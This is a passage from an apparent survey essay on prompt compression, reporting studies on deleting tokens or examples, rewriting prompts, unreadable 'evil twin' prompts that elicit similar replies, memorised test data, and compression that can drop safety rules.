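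Many compression methods are especially likely to delete numbers because they remove tokens that a language model can easily predict, assuming that predictable text carries little information. *The Perplexity Paradox* (2026) examined 723 tokens and found that this rule kept the unusual-looking symbols in computer code but deleted numbers from maths problems, because numbers appear in predictable places in a sentence. As a result, the method worked better on code.

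Adeyemi and colleagues deleted words by their grammatical type instead. Removing only function words lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 89.8% to 74.4%. Keeping only nouns, verbs and numbers lowered it to 22.1%. The model therefore needs not just the numbers but also the words that show which is larger, which comes first and what to do with them. Shorter questions didn't save money on most models. With function words removed, GPT-5.4 received 15 fewer tokens per question but generated 18 more, and its cost rose by 15.4%.

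Their results for stronger cuts are harder to interpret because the low scores reflect both the missing information in the prompt and a lower limit on reply length. As the researchers cut the prompt down to only nouns and numbers, they lowered the limit from 400 tokens to 150. At that level, GPT-4o scored 5.7% on the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50%, so most of its replies can't have contained a readable "yes" or "no". Claude Haiku 4.5's replies to commonsense questions averaged 147 tokens, so many probably ended before the answer.

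Cutting examples or instructions is often harmless and can improve accuracy. *DiffuMask* (2026) improved accuracy on maths problems by removing some of the 32 worked examples in each prompt. *EfficientSkill* (2026) shortened the instructions for AI agents by 23% to 59%, and average accuracy on spreadsheet tasks rose from 62.9% to 70.4%, though the method also gave the agents reusable code, which may explain part of the gain. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, even improved results by cutting randomly chosen examples down to apparent gibberish. Because these shortened prompts work better than the originals, they don't preserve the original outputs. These methods search for the prompt with the highest score instead.

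Rewriting can shorten a prompt more than deleting words can. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) asked language models to condense 60 open-ended prompts, which averaged 128 words. Depending on the model and method, the new prompts were 4% to 25% as long as the originals, and the replies to them scored 0.88 to 0.90 for similarity in meaning to the original replies. At 4%, an average prompt shrinks to about five words, which can't preserve all the details of someone's situation, so the similarity score probably missed many of the differences between replies. Juston and colleagues acknowledge that the score can overlook nuances. They don't report the scores for two replies to the same original prompt or for replies to unrelated prompts, which would help readers interpret the results.

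### Unreadable prompts with similar replies

A search that can choose any tokens may find prompts that people can't read. Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 replies to an ordinary prompt, then changed the tokens of a new prompt one at a time to make those replies as likely as possible. They call the resulting prompts "evil twins". For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a KL divergence of 3.7. They then showed GPT-4 the 100 replies and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", is readable but had a divergence of 19.4, perhaps because it doesn't specify exactly two ways.

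A divergence of 3.7 means that a typical reply is about 40 times less likely with the twin than with the original prompt. Over a 100-token reply, that is only 0.037 nats per token, so the two prompts have similar effects but aren't interchangeable. Across 100 prompts, the twins were closer to the originals than GPT-4's guesses were in 92% of cases when the search started from those guesses, but in only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

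The twins are not shortened prompts, and most of their strange tokens matter. Replacing one token with an "unknown" marker usually changed the replies more for a twin than for an ordinary prompt, which suggests that the replies depend on more than the words "aerate soil".

The researchers gave 100 twins made for Vicuna to both Vicuna and other models, then had GPT-4 rate the replies. Gemini Pro's replies received the top rating for 75 of the twins, Vicuna's for 71, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) also found unreadable strings that worked across models. Its search chose strings that models could translate back into the original text, so the strings still contained the original information in another form.

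Many prompts can also work almost equally well. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) tested every possible prompt up to a certain length on small networks that predict binary sequences. Many had a KL divergence close to zero, and the best few were hard to tell apart.

### Text the model can supply itself

A model can sometimes fill in what a shortened prompt leaves out. If a prompt ends with "Reply in English" and the model would reply in English without it, delta debugging will delete the instruction, even though the model would have followed "Reply in French". As with the name "Broncos" in the football question, replacing the text is a more direct test of whether the model uses it than deleting it.

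*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* tested deleting parts of the prompt but not replacing them. Its larger models may have needed less of the prompt because they could infer more of the task. That would also help explain why the shortest prompt, from Llama 3.3, worked poorly for other models.

A model may also have memorized the test question. Raiyan and colleagues kept a random half of each prompt and found that o3-mini still classified about 89% of reviews correctly. They suspect that the model's training data included the test data, but they list other explanations, including general knowledge and clues in the remaining words. Models also did well with the 80% of tokens that had the lowest scores, but this comparison is weaker than it seems because at least three quarters of those tokens are also among the 80% with the highest scores. When the researchers kept only the lowest-scoring half, which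 has no overlap with the highest-scoring half, accuracy on reviews fell to between 63% and 70%.

New test questions, or old ones with changed facts, would help to separate memory from the other explanations. If a model gives the original answer to a maths problem without a necessary number, it has probably memorised the answer. If it correctly completes a common phrase in a new problem, it is using general knowledge of language. The model didn't need the deleted text to produce its output in either case, but only general knowledge is likely to help with other problems.

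The difference matters most for instructions that rarely apply. A customer-service prompt might include the rule "Never give out a customer's address". If no test conversation mentions an address, the search can delete the rule without changing any reply. Raiyan and colleagues warn that compression can remove safety rules and words such as "not", and advise against using their method on prompts where every constraint has to hold.
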